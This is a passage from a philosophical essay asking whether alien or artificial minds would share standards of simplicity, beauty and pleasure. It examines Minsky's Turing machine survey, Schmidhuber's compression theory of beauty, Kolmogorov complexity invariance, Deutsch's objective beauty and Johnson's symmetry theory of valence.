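Minsky also tries making two numbers equal, 139 and 145. Then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. The system is consistent and works like a clock with six hours. He dismisses such systems as useless for keeping track of real things, but people use one for the days of the week. They are also simple and resemble arithmetic without being identical to it, so they are counterexamples to his thesis that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated. An animal that cared more about the time of day than about how many eggs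 it had might evolve a clock arithmetic first. Minsky grants that whether two ideas are similar depends on what you want to use them for. His thesis is more plausible if it covers only systems for counting things that stay put.

He argues that the isolation exists because there are few small sets of rules. Suppose one of the 4,096 machines, starting from a blank tape, writes a row of a thousand binary digits. There are about eight trillion ways to change exactly five of those digits, so hardly any of the altered rows could come from another machine of that size. This is a good reason to expect few simple things to have simple neighbours, but some do. For example, a row of a thousand zeros is very similar to a row of 999 zeros, and both have short descriptions.

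### What the experiment supports

Minsky's survey is almost certainly the one of all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols that his friend Stephen Wolfram (2016) describes in *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)*. Wolfram quotes a note from Minsky's 1967 textbook, in which Minsky wrote that he and Bobrow had reduced the machines to "thirty-odd cases (unpublishable)". They never published the cases, so later counts are the best available check.

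Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, gave the same machines numbers written in binary and treated a machine as finished when its head reached the right-hand end of the tape. Seventeen of the machines add 1 to a number, but together the 4,096 machines compute 351 different functions. Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011), in *Program-size versus Time complexity*, wrote the input as a row of 1s instead and found 74 functions. More than a quarter of the machines (1,055) returned their input unchanged.

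These counts don't directly contradict Minsky, who was interested in machines that keep lengthening a string rather than in functions computed by machines that stop. But they show how much his claim depends on what one calls interesting. Two of the machines that Joosten and colleagues ran took 8,388,605 steps on the largest input. Their behaviour is elaborate, but the result is trivial because the tape ends exactly as it started. Wolfram describes another machine that computes a function no other machine in the set computes, and its longest running time grows with the square of the input's length. Someone who found that machine interesting would not say that all the interesting machines do the same thing.

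Some of the arithmetic in Wolfram's version also comes from the decision to read the tape as a binary number. If a machine stops after visiting only the last few digits, it leaves the rest unchanged. A machine that changes a final 001 to 110, for example, adds five to every number with that ending. Joosten and colleagues prove that every function computed this way consists of pieces of the form "$x$ plus a constant".

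Slightly larger machines are much more varied. Joosten and colleagues found that machines with three states and two symbols compute 3,886 functions. In 1991 Wolfram looked at the roughly three million machines with two states and three symbols, and found a few that generate immense complexity. Minsky told him that he hadn't felt inclined to go further after all the work on the smaller set. No machine in that smaller set is universal, meaning able to imitate every other machine, so none could run an arbitrary program, let alone a mind. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports a proof that even three states and two symbols are too few for universality.

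Minsky could reply that his claim concerns only what a search finds first. But what it finds first depends on the order of the search, which depends on the formalism. A Turing machine that may be universal is number 596,440 in the list Wolfram Science uses, whereas comparable examples have smaller numbers among cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. Translating a program from one formalism to another adds a fixed length, which matters little for a long program, but for a machine with four rules the translation could easily be longer than the machine. One could even design a formalism in which counting takes a thousand instructions and some bizarre process takes one.

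Evolution doesn't work through a list of Turing machines, and how easily something evolves depends on chemistry and on what has already evolved. Minsky may still be right about counting, since creatures in any world with separate, lasting objects would find it useful. But that reason comes from his economics argument, and the Turing machine experiment adds little to it.

Watumull and Chomsky (2020) put more weight on the experiment than Minsky did. In *Rethinking universality*, they describe arithmetic as an "attractor" among possible mathematical structures and suggest that the same is true of Merge, the operation of taking two objects and forming the set that contains both. They think Merge underlies human grammar, so they expect alien languages to resemble ours. But Minsky, in a passage they quote, calls the experiment a "tiny fragment of evidence".

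Watumull and Chomsky also consider an objection from the physicist Mark Alford, that the next aliens we meet might have a different mathematics. (Tegmark expects other observers to find the same mathematics.) They answer that linguists once thought human languages could differ without limit, and were wrong. But human language is a poor guide to aliens, because all human speakers have the same kind of brain.

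### Shared concepts and different tastes

Minsky says his arguments may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control over the physical world. After that, we may be "unable to sympathize with what they come to regard as important", though we might still recognise how they keep account of space and time.

Suppose, though, that Minsky is right about everything else, and that all aliens capable of building spaceships count, divide the world into objects and use time and memory sparingly. They would then have good reason to use short descriptions and procedures, as does the twin that loves patternless rows. But that wouldn't show that they care about simplicity for its own sake, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that capability alone would make them care.

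Two minds can share the concept of a goal without sharing any goals. Two chess players both understand wanting checkmate, but each wants to prevent the other's. Minsky hopes that we could discuss trade with aliens, but trade often depends on the two sides wanting different things. Merchants from two planets could agree on every sum in a contract while each thought that the goods they received were valuable and the goods they gave up were nearly worthless.

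Minsky's own remarks about arithmetic provide a more ordinary example. He says that some children discover a universe of different ways to add, but that most find arithmetic dull. They all learn the same arithmetic with the same kind of brain, yet they disagree about whether it is worth thinking about.

Perhaps sparseness could apply to standards directly, but it gives a mind no reason to adopt "prefer the shorter description" rather than the twin's rule, "prefer the longer description". Arithmetic is isolated because small changes wreck it, whereas changing "shorter" to "longer" leaves a rule that is just as simple and consistent. A search through simple rules might find the first rule early, as Minsky thinks it would find counting, but it would probably find the second at about the same time.

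## The case that beauty is short description

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that a short explanation of past observations usually captures a regularity that also helps to predict future ones. Every intelligent system with goals should therefore try to compress what it has observed. He equates the beauty of a thing, for a given observer, with how briefly that observer can describe it. If he is right, all intelligent minds might judge beauty by the same rule.

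### Beauty and interestingness

Under Schmidhuber's rule, the most beautiful of the patterns that an observer regards as comparable, such as faces, is the one with the shortest description, given the observer's own way of encoding and remembering things. For example, someone who has seen many faces can save memory by storing a typical face and recording only how each new face differs from it. A face close to the typical one takes few bits to record, so it looks more beautiful than an unusual one. Schmidhuber thinks this explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day.

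Let $L(D, O(t))$ be the number of bits that an observer $O$ needs at time $t$ to encode an observation $D$, given what $O$ already knows. The beauty of $D$ for that observer is then

$$B(D, O(t)) = -L(D, O(t))$$

Schmidhuber writes that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, but his examples show he means that beauty increases as the number of bits falls, hence the minus sign.

He defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty increases while the observer learns:

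$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

You have nothing left to learn from a song you have just heard ten times, and a song in a completely unfamiliar style may sound like noise. Schmidhuber recommends a song new enough to contain a pattern you don't know but familiar enough for you to learn it quickly.

For a computer that learns in steps, he replaces the derivative with a difference. Let $h$ be everything the computer has observed so far, and let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to encode it. If learning turns $p_{\text{old}}$ into $p_{\text{new}}$, the computer receives the reward

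$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both programs have to encode the same history. Otherwise the computer could earn a reward just by moving on to easier data.

The mathematician George David Birkhoff anticipated this theory in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), which rated objects by the ratio of their order to their complexity. Later writers used information theory to look for an ideal balance between the expected and the unexpected. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) says that his theory needs no ideal ratio, because the value of an aesthetic experience depends on how much a particular observer learns from it. This makes the theory more flexible, but an object no longer has a single score on which all minds could agree.

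Schmidhuber's evidence that people follow the rule is mostly anecdotal. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) presents a drawing of a woman's face whose main features lie on a simple grid of lines. Some people told him the face was beautiful. But he had failed hundreds of times before he found a grid that matched a pretty face, so the drawing shows that a simple face can be beautiful, but not that simple faces usually are.

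### A thousand digits of pi

Suppose two observers each look at two rows of a thousand decimal digits. One row is the beginning of pi, and the other comes from rolling a ten-sided die. The first observer sees no pattern in either row. There are $10^{1000}$ possible rows, so to record one of them he needs

$$\log_2 10^{1000} = 1000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 3{,}322 \text{ bits}$$

He finds the two rows equally beautiful, or equally dull.

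The second observer knows a rule that generates the digits of pi. Suppose the rule takes 800 bits to write as a program, including the instruction to stop after a thousand digits. She still needs 3,322 bits to describe the die rolls, but at most 800 to describe the digits of pi, so she finds the digits much more beautiful than the rolls. If she teaches the first observer the rule, his description of pi will shrink by 2,522 bits, and he will find the digits interesting while it shrinks.

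An observer might never find the rule behind pi's digits without being told it. Schmidhuber notes that looking for statistical patterns in a limited stretch of the digits predicts the next digit no better than guessing, because every combination of digits appears as often as it would by chance. (Mathematicians believe this but haven't proved it.) To discover the rule, the observer has to search through programs that could generate the digits.

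These two observers follow the same rule of taste but reach different verdicts. Schmidhuber's example is Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which people tend to appreciate more if they have studied its principles. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a similar point about Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Two people walk past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3, and one already knows that the next is number 5. He will be more inclined than his friend to think that the numbers are primes (the example counts 1 as a prime), though he may still find it simpler to suppose that number 4 is missing.

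It isn't clear that Schmidhuber's rule amounts to a shared standard. "Prefer whatever is shortest for you" ranks objects only once we know who "you" are. Similarly, people who all prefer their own mother's cooking share a rule but may not agree about a single dish. For minds to agree about objects, their descriptions of each object would need to be similar in length.

### The invariance theorem

A theorem from the 1960s seems to show that they would. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits it to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who found it independently. For any two suitable universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

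$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

Here $K_U(x)$ is the description length of $x$ on $U$, and $c$ depends on the two machines but not on the object.

The constant comes from the fixed translating program that lets one universal computer run another's programs. If one mind describes things in the programming language Python and another in LISP, the shortest LISP description exceeds the shortest Python one by at most the length of a Python interpreter written in LISP. The same holds in the other direction for a LISP interpreter written in Python, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

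The machines have to be suitable because some universal machines use wasteful codes. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a machine that reads its programs as tally marks. A program that takes 20 bits elsewhere could need about a million marks on this machine, and the gap would grow with the length of the program. The notes also point out that if a universal machine can simulate every physical system, no physical system can give descriptions shorter than that machine's by more than a constant, so an alien brain couldn't either.

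This guarantees some agreement about which things have shorter descriptions. Suppose one mind's shortest description of $x$ is more than $2c$ bits shorter than its shortest description of $y$. On the other mind's machine, the shortest description of $x$ can be at most $c$ bits longer and that of $y$ at most $c$ bits shorter, so $x$ still has the shorter description. If both minds follow Schmidhuber's rule and can find the shortest descriptions, both will find $x$ more beautiful. The shortest descriptions of a million zeros and a million coin tosses differ in length by nearly a million bits, so the two minds will agree about them unless $c$ is close to half a million bits or more.

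How much agreement this guarantees in practice depends on $c$. Kolmogorov supposed that "reasonable" machines would give estimates that differed by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If $c$ is 300, two minds must agree about any two objects whose description lengths differ by more than 600 bits, which is about a line of ordinary text at eight bits per character. If $c$ is 20,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or about 5,000 characters. A sonnet has about 600 characters, so the theorem would allow the two minds to disagree about every pair of sonnets.

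The theorem is also about the shortest possible descriptions, while Schmidhuber's rule is about the descriptions an observer has found. The two observers of pi could have had the same reference machine. They disagreed because one of them hadn't found the short program, and no general procedure would have found it for him.

### A machine that reverses the order

The constant can also be as large as we like. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with an ordinary universal machine and a row of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short description on that machine. He then defines a second machine. If its input is just 0, it prints the coin tosses. If its input begins with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but the coin tosses have a one-bit description on it.

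The same trick can reverse the order of any finite set of objects. Take three rows of a thousand binary digits: all zeros, the beginning of pi, and coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the zeros have the shortest description and the coin tosses the longest. Now build a machine that works like this:

| Input | What the machine does | Cost of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prints the coin tosses | 1 bit |
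| 00 | Prints the digits of pi | 2 bits |
| 000 | Prints the zeros | 3 bits |
| 0000 followed by a program | Runs the program as the ordinary machine would | 4 bits more than on the ordinary machine |

A mind with this reference machine would find the coin tosses the most beautiful of the three rows and the zeros the least. It would agree about these rows with the twin that loves long descriptions, even though it preferred short ones. For $n$ objects, the machine needs $n$ such entries and $n + 1$ zeros in front of every ordinary program. The object with the longest description on the ordinary machine gets the shortest code.

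This method can't reverse the order of all objects at once. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other row of its length. But no machine covered by the theorem can make this true at every length. The description of a row of zeros grows only as fast as the number of digits needed to write its length, so a long enough row will be simpler than coin tosses, whatever the constant. The choice of machine can still change the order of short objects. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, notes that for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity as low as possible.

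### Looking for a natural machine

Using these machines seems like cheating, because they contain copies of the objects they describe briefly. A mind could reverse its verdicts on everything it would ever see only if it started with a stored copy of all of it, and no mind with limited memory could do that for long. Perhaps we should consider only simple reference machines, and expect any mind that evolved or was built to have one.

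We can measure how simple a machine is only relative to a reference machine. Müller tried to avoid this circularity by comparing how easily machines imitate each other. His strange machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the strange one. So he imagined a random walk among universal machines. Coin tosses supply the current machine's input, and the walk moves to whichever machine that input makes it imitate. Machines that are hard to imitate should come up rarely. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares would be natural weights.

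Müller proved that the walk never settles down in this way. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines, each slightly different from the one before, in which the first imitates the second with probability 1/2, the second imitates the third with probability 3/4, the third imitates the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the series at the first machine has at least that chance of following it forever and never coming back.

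Müller did find smaller collections of machines in which the walk settles down, but someone has to choose the collection. You can relabel the outputs of all the machines in any collection that works and get another that works just as well. He compares this to describing a box of gas, where listing the particles' positions first gives a different row of digits than listing their velocities first, even though the gas is the same. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constant will run into this problem. His argument suggests that mathematics alone won't determine a preferred machine, though it doesn't prove this for every possible approach.

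Limits on time don't select one either. Schmidhuber suggests a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. Even if every mind used this measure, its results would depend on the machine that ran the programs.

The structure of the world might narrow the choice of reference machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which looks for a practical test of intelligence, says that no universal machine is canonical, but suggests that anyone using a complex reference machine should choose one that closely resembles the structure of the real world. Evolution might favour minds that work like such machines, since short codes for the things around them save memory. Minds that evolved in similar surroundings could then have similar codes.

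Learning could also lead minds with different machines to make similar predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* considers a predictor that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and updates them by Bayes's rule. Suppose the true hypothesis generates a fixed sequence, and the predictor initially gives it probability $w$. At each step, the probability the predictor gives to the symbol that actually comes next falls short of 1 by some amount. Over an infinite future, these shortfalls add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a mind that initially gives the true hypothesis a probability of $2^{-100}$, the total is at most about 69. If another mind's machine makes that hypothesis 900 bits longer, so that it starts at $2^{-1000}$, the total is at most about 693. The second mind may learn more slowly, but after both have watched the same sequence for long enough, their predictions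 will be almost identical.

An observer needs few bits to record what it expects, so under Schmidhuber's rule these two minds would also come to agree about the beauty of what the sequence produced next. This seems to me the best argument that his rule would make minds agree about beauty, but it applies only to minds with a shared history. It gives no reason to expect agreement with a mind that has watched a world with different regularities, or about objects unlike anything the two minds have seen.

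### Why a blank page is dull

A blank page has a shorter description than almost any drawing, so Schmidhuber's rule seems to make the page more beautiful. He replies that beauty and interest are different, and that "known beauty is boring". An agent that stays in the dark can describe everything it sees in very few bits, and an agent watching random dots on a screen can't compress what it sees at all. Neither agent gets better at compressing, so neither has a reason to keep looking.

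Suppose an observer studies three rows of a thousand decimal digits and learns the rule for pi along the way. Suppose also that a row of zeros takes 50 bits to describe.

| Row | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Beginning of pi | 3,322 | 800 | 2,522 |
| Rolls of a ten-sided die | 3,322 | 3,322 | 0 |

Only pi is interesting, which fits most people's reaction fairly well. But the row of zeros is still the most beautiful, before and after. The reply explains why nobody looks at a blank page for long, but it doesn't show that the page isn't beautiful.

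Schmidhuber could say that the rule doesn't rank a blank page against a portrait because the two aren't comparable. Schmidhuber (1997), in *Low-Complexity Art*, likewise asks for drawings that "look right" as well as having short descriptions. This is sensible, but it makes shortness only part of the standard. Whether a drawing of a butterfly looks right depends on how butterflies look to the viewer, and an alien with different eyes might not think it looks right at all.

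If we used interestingness instead of beauty as the standard, very different minds would be less likely to agree. Interestingness depends on progress in finding shorter descriptions, which depends on what an observer doesn't yet know. A mind that always had the shortest description of everything it had seen would make no progress and find nothing interesting, while a beginner might be fascinated.

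Maximising progress could also lead to strange tastes. When Schmidhuber presented the theory in 2009, Yudkowsky objected that an agent could do very well by building a device that encrypts regular data and then reveals the key. Suppose the device scrambles a million zeros with a secret 256-bit key. The result looks like a million bits of noise until the device prints the key, and then the observer's description shrinks by nearly a million bits. The device can repeat this every minute with a new key. By Schmidhuber's formula, watching it could be more rewarding than any symphony, but probably few people would agree.

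### Compressing without enjoying it

A mind can also be good at compression and take no pleasure in it. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper lists four parts of a curious agent: a model of the world, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward for each improvement, and a separate system that chooses actions to get more reward. If we remove the reward for improvement and keep a reward for something else, such as finding food, the agent can still learn and compress, but it will value compression only as a means of finding food.

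Different rewards can also give agents with equally good models very different tastes. Schmidhuber describes a place with red boxes that contain new, learnable patterns and blue boxes that contain random noise. An agent that enjoys progress learns to open the red ones. But the curious agents that he designed in 1990 received a reward for every prediction error, on the assumption that errors would lead to learning. An agent of that kind could become stuck on the blue boxes, since noise produces errors for ever, and he changed the reward in 1991 for this reason. He contrasts both designs with a theory by Karl Friston and colleagues, in which agents act so as to make their perceptions predictable. As Schmidhuber describes them, such agents would presumably rather leave all the boxes shut. (Friston and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that their agents should retire to a dark room.)

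Schmidhuber has a reason to expect many minds to enjoy progress for its own sake. He grants that an ideal learner could work out for itself whether curiosity was useful in its surroundings. But this could take a real agent an enormous amount of time, especially if food or other outside rewards were rare, so he thinks it is better to build curiosity in from the start. He also reports experiments in which agents with this built-in reward collected outside rewards faster. Evolution might have done the same for animals, so that they value progress for its own sake and not only because it is useful.

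But this argument depends on the agent's environment. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". If food were plentiful and most unopened boxes contained poison, an agent that compressed its memories efficiently but felt no urge to learn anything new would probably outlive a curious one.

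## The case that beauty or pleasure is an objective feature of the world

Schmidhuber's rule defines an object's beauty only relative to a particular observer. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Michael Johnson each defend a standard that would exist even if no two minds agreed about it. Deutsch thinks some beauty is as objective as the laws of physics, and Johnson thinks the pleasantness of any experience depends on the symmetry of that experience, no matter who has it. The twin that loves patternless rows may be mistaken about beauty if Deutsch is right, and if Johnson is right, there is at least a fact about how much the twin enjoys them.

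### Why people like flowers

Flowers evolved to attract insects, which carry pollen from one flower to the next. Flowers did not evolve to please people, but people find them beautiful anyway. In *Why are Flowers Beautiful?*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that flowers meet a standard of beauty that doesn't belong to any one species.

Within a species, almost any signal will do. If female birds inherit a liking for blue patches and males inherit the patches, blue works, but any other colour would work as well. Flowers and insects had no such shared convention to start from, and a plant that copied another's signal could get its pollen carried without making nectar. Flowers therefore needed patterns that were hard for other plants to copy and that insects could tell from crude imitations. Deutsch guesses that the easiest way to signal between such different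 species is to use patterns that are objectively beautiful. That would explain why people respond to these patterns too, although people played no part in their evolution.

OnFiction's *David Deutsch on Objective Beauty* (2012) describes Deutsch's distinction between parochial and universal beauty. Parochial beauty is local to a species, culture or individual and mostly serves to convey information, while universal beauty is the same for everyone. Deutsch thinks artists who look for universal beauty resemble scientists, because both want explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing the details would ruin them. He expects parochial art to reach an end point but the search for universal beauty to go on forever. His view therefore doesn't require existing minds to agree, since some may have got further in that search than others.

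One possible reply to the twin is that beautiful things are hard to vary, while the things the twin admires are easy to vary. If you change one digit of pi, you no longer have pi, but if you change one coin toss in a patternless row, the new row is just as patternless. However, whether something is hard to vary depends on the purpose it serves. The combination of a safe is very hard to vary if the purpose is to open the safe, yet nobody finds it beautiful. A row of coin tosses is also hard to vary if the purpose is to record those particular tosses.

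### Other explanations for the flowers

In *Why is There So Much Beauty in the World?*, Sheldrake quotes Charles Darwin's simpler explanation that flowers became conspicuous against green leaves, and beautiful as a result, so that insects could easily see them. Darwin noticed that wind-pollinated flowers never have brightly coloured petals. Any eye that can tell the colours apart can easily see a red or blue patch among leaves, whether or not the patch is beautiful.

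A traffic cone on a lawn is conspicuous but not beautiful, so conspicuousness alone doesn't explain why people find flowers beautiful. But flowers also tend to have simple, regular shapes with repeated parts, which are easy to recognise and remember. If people enjoy what they can perceive easily, they will enjoy many of the patterns that suit insects, because both visual systems have to pick objects out of a cluttered scene. Bees and people also inherited light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor, so they aren't minds of separate origin. A creature that navigated by sonar would be a better test of whether the beauty of flowers is objective.

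According to OnFiction, Deutsch denies that inborn preferences for particular colours, contrasts or shapes explain why we like flowers. Hůla and Flegr (2016), in *What flowers do we like?*, asked 2,006 people in the Czech Republic to rate the beauty of 52 flower images. The ratings depended more on shape than on colour, and simple flowers with radial symmetry were rated highest. People also preferred sharp outlines, and liked blue most and yellow least. Yellow flowers attract plenty of insects, so success with insects doesn't explain why people liked yellow least. The survey shows that people prefer particular colours and shapes, but not whether these preferences are inborn or whether they pick out something objective.

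Deutsch's choice of examples may also be biased. Some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat. They signal between species just as roses do, but most people find them disgusting. Deutsch could answer that these flowers imitate a signal flies already responded to, so no new standard had to evolve. Conversely, the peacock's tail evolved as a signal within one species, where almost anything could have worked, and people admire it as much as any flower. He could say that a signal within a species may happen to be objectively beautiful as well. Each answer is reasonable, but together they make it hard to see what evidence would count against his view.

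One could test Deutsch's argument by choosing, without regard to looks, a sample of signals between species, including the warning colours of wasps and poisonous frogs, and a sample of signals within species. If people who didn't know which were which found the signals between species more beautiful, Deutsch would have much better evidence. The sample should exclude garden flowers, because they have been bred to please people.

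### Which standards a culture could adopt

Deutsch also argues from human cultures. In *Why are Flowers Beautiful?*, he complains that other theories assume, with little or no argument, that for any logically possible standard of beauty there could be a culture whose people were deeply moved by art that met it. He thinks it much more plausible that only very exceptional standards could become a culture's norm or occupy a great artist for a lifetime.

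He is probably right about human cultures. It is hard to imagine a nation that weeps over rows of digits that compress to exactly half their length. But a culture of twins might find it just as hard to imagine being moved by a fugue. Every culture we know of is human, so the human brain may be what rules out most standards.

Deutsch adds that relativists struggle to explain what people are doing when they think they are improving a tradition. OnFiction gives supporting examples. Leonard Bernstein is said to have dropped a plan to record Mahler's First Symphony after hearing Bruno Walter's version, and reading Proust is said to have nearly silenced Virginia Woolf. The review concludes that such reactions make no sense unless beauty is objective.

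They would make sense, though, if Bernstein and Walter had the same standard. Dog breeders improve a breed by the breed's own standard, and one might give up after seeing a rival's dog, but this doesn't make the flat face that a standard calls for objectively good. Deutsch has a better example when people revise the standard itself and believe the new one is better. Even then, a relativist can say that the new standard satisfies more of what those people already wanted.

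Another objection is that no observation could show that one thing is more beautiful than another. Deutsch concedes that nobody can deduce aesthetic values from scientific theories. But he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that scientists don't deduce their theories from observations either. They guess and then criticise their guesses, and artists can do the same. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a proof. But a scientific guess can fail a test that both sides accept, whereas the twin and the original mind make identical predictions about everything, so no such test could decide between them. Deutsch's account allows for objective beauty but gives little reason to think that the twin would ever recognise it.

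### From an experience to its symmetry

Pleasure might be a better candidate than beauty for an objective standard, since it seems to be a plain fact that a burn hurts. *Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2016) proposes the symmetry theory of valence, where valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is.

Johnson starts from the premise that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object with the same structure. Orange looks closer to red than to blue, for example, so the object for an experience of seeing all three colours would contain a matching relation. He takes this idea from integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory that an experience corresponds to a structure of causes and effects within the system that has it. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) applies the idea to the experience of space, time and objects. It describes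 felt space, for instance, as spots that include, connect and fuse with one another. This is still some way from a complete description of anyone's experience, and it leaves out pleasure and pain.

Johnson next assumes that valence, or how good or bad an experience feels overall, is real and that the mathematical object encodes it. He expects a concise equation, rather than an endless list, to give the valence of each experience. His main defence is that people act as though some experiences are objectively better than others. But people's choices show only that each person ranks their own experiences, not that a person's toothache and a bat's hunger belong on the same scale.

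Finally, he proposes that the property is the object's symmetry. He doesn't deduce this, but argues that valence affects an experience as a whole, is simple, isn't made of parts and matters a great deal, so the matching mathematical property should have the same features. Symmetry fits, and physicists already consider it very important. He also looks for things that feel better than evolution would lead us to expect, such as music, because he assumes they reveal what pleasure is.

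These hints are a reason to take symmetry seriously, but they also fit other properties, such as the number of elements in an object, which is global and simple too. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) points out that IIT assigns experiences no valence, and identifies valence with a rate of change that a system registers through its internal signals. On that theory, the symmetry of an experience at one moment wouldn't determine how it felt.

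### One scale for every conscious mind

*Symmetry Theory of Valence*, from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which Johnson co-founded, presents the theory as a law of nature that holds for all conscious systems. According to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*, Johnson decided in 2023 that the ideal measure of symmetry is the size of the object's symmetry group, which for a simple figure is the number of its symmetries.

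Suppose the experiences of a person, an octopus and an alien correspond to three flat figures: a triangle with unequal sides, a non-square rectangle and a square. The triangle has one symmetry (leaving everything in place), the rectangle has four and the square has eight. If more symmetry means more pleasure, the alien's experience is the most pleasant and the person's the least. We can rank them without knowing what any of them likes, what their brains are made of or whether they have a word for pleasure.

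But the scale ranks experiences, not their causes. Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, says that rich food isn't itself symmetrical. Our nervous systems respond to it with a more symmetrical state because eating it helped our ancestors reproduce. An alien with a different history could respond the same way to engine oil. The twin could have a perfectly symmetrical experience while looking at a row of coin tosses. So minds could share a scale of pleasure and still disagree about every proof, face and song. QRI expects symmetrical sights and sounds to produce symmetrical experiences more often than not, which would bring some agreement, but how often this happens must depend on the brain.

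Pain is harder to place on the scale. QRI gives a major chord as an example of high valence, nails on a chalkboard as low and white noise as neutral. Gómez-Emilsson expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular, like a lattice with a few flaws, and noise to feel close to neutral. But a lattice with a few points out of place and a random scatter of points can both have just one symmetry. Counting symmetries would then give agony and indifference the same score, so the theory needs a second measure. *A review of Principia Qualia* quotes Johnson's reason for not going into this in 2016: a formula for suffering might be dangerous.

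Johnson also suggests compressibility as a practical substitute for the number of symmetries, but the two can differ. For example, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order are compressible but not symmetrical.

At the top of the scale, the measure favours emptiness. If an object has ten elements and no relations between them, every rearrangement leaves it unchanged, so it has

$$10! = 3{,}628{,}800$$

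symmetries. If we add relations that tell the elements apart, the number falls to one. Gómez-Emilsson accepts something like this consequence, since he expects extremely pleasant experiences to contain almost no information. The example he gives of a highly symmetrical state is deep meditation, along with the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT. *A review of Principia Qualia* objects that using physical symmetry as a guide would make uniform rocks happy, and notes Johnson's own remark that maximising symmetry makes IIT's measure of consciousness drop very quickly. Johnson can reply that a rock has no experience to be symmetrical. But he then needs a separate theory of which things have experiences, and he doesn't yet have one.

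### Which representation counts

The main objection is that one can represent the same experiences in different ways, and their symmetries may depend on which way one chooses.

Suppose researchers represent each experience as a triangle, and count it as pleasant if the triangle has mirror symmetry. Someone else then rewrites their records by moving every point to the right by a distance equal to its height:

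$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y,\; y)$$

This is a shear, the change you make to a pack of cards when you push the top sideways. It loses no information, because moving every point back again recovers the original records. But look at what happens to two of the triangles:

| Experience | Corners before the shear | Mirror symmetry | Corners after the shear | Mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) | Yes | (−1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 2) | No |
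| B | (−1, 0), (1, 0), (−2, 2) | No | (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) | Yes |

A is pleasant and B isn't according to the original records, and the new records reverse this. Both sets of triangles match the experiences one to one, and what people felt doesn't depend on which set is used.

A defender of the theory can reply that the mirror should move along with the triangle. The original reflection sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(-x, y)$. After the shear, the matching operation sends $(x, y)$ to $(2y - x, y)$, which swaps the two bottom corners of A and leaves the top corner where it is. If we count this as a symmetry, A hasn't lost any symmetry. More generally, two objects with exactly the same relations between their parts always have the same symmetries, and Tegmark treats such objects as the same structure.

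The reply is correct, but it raises the question of which relations matter. The new operation changes the lengths of some lines, so it is a symmetry only if length doesn't matter. If only straightness and proportion along a line matter, then B and every other triangle have a symmetry of the same kind, and all experiences come out equally pleasant. If length does matter, Johnson has to specify whether the lengths before or after the shear belong to the experience. Requiring the object to have "the same structure" as the experience doesn't determine how pleasant it is until somebody lists the relations that the experience contains.

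QRI denies that the choice is arbitrary. Johnson has suggested that it may become trivial once researchers know which physical thing is conscious and where its boundaries are, because the object might then be the physical description of that thing. He may be right, but he has acknowledged that his theory relies on a full theory of consciousness that doesn't exist yet.

Until then, QRI suggests choosing the object that can be derived from the brain data by the transformation with the shortest description. Description length depends on the reference machine, and a shear adds only a few symbols to a program, so changing the machine could easily change which object is chosen. QRI also needs an argument for its view that plausible candidates are unlikely to differ dramatically in symmetry, because the two triangles show that even a very simple recoding can produce such a difference.

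### Tests of the theory

Testing the theory directly would mean constructing the mathematical object for someone's experience, measuring its symmetry and asking how the experience felt. Nobody can do the first step, so Johnson assumes that symmetry in brain activity roughly follows symmetry in the object, and proposes indirect tests. He predicts that pleasant brain states should be easier to compress than unpleasant ones. He also predicts that gentle magnetic stimulation of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, should feel much better at rates such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 pulses a second than at slightly mistuned rates such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02.

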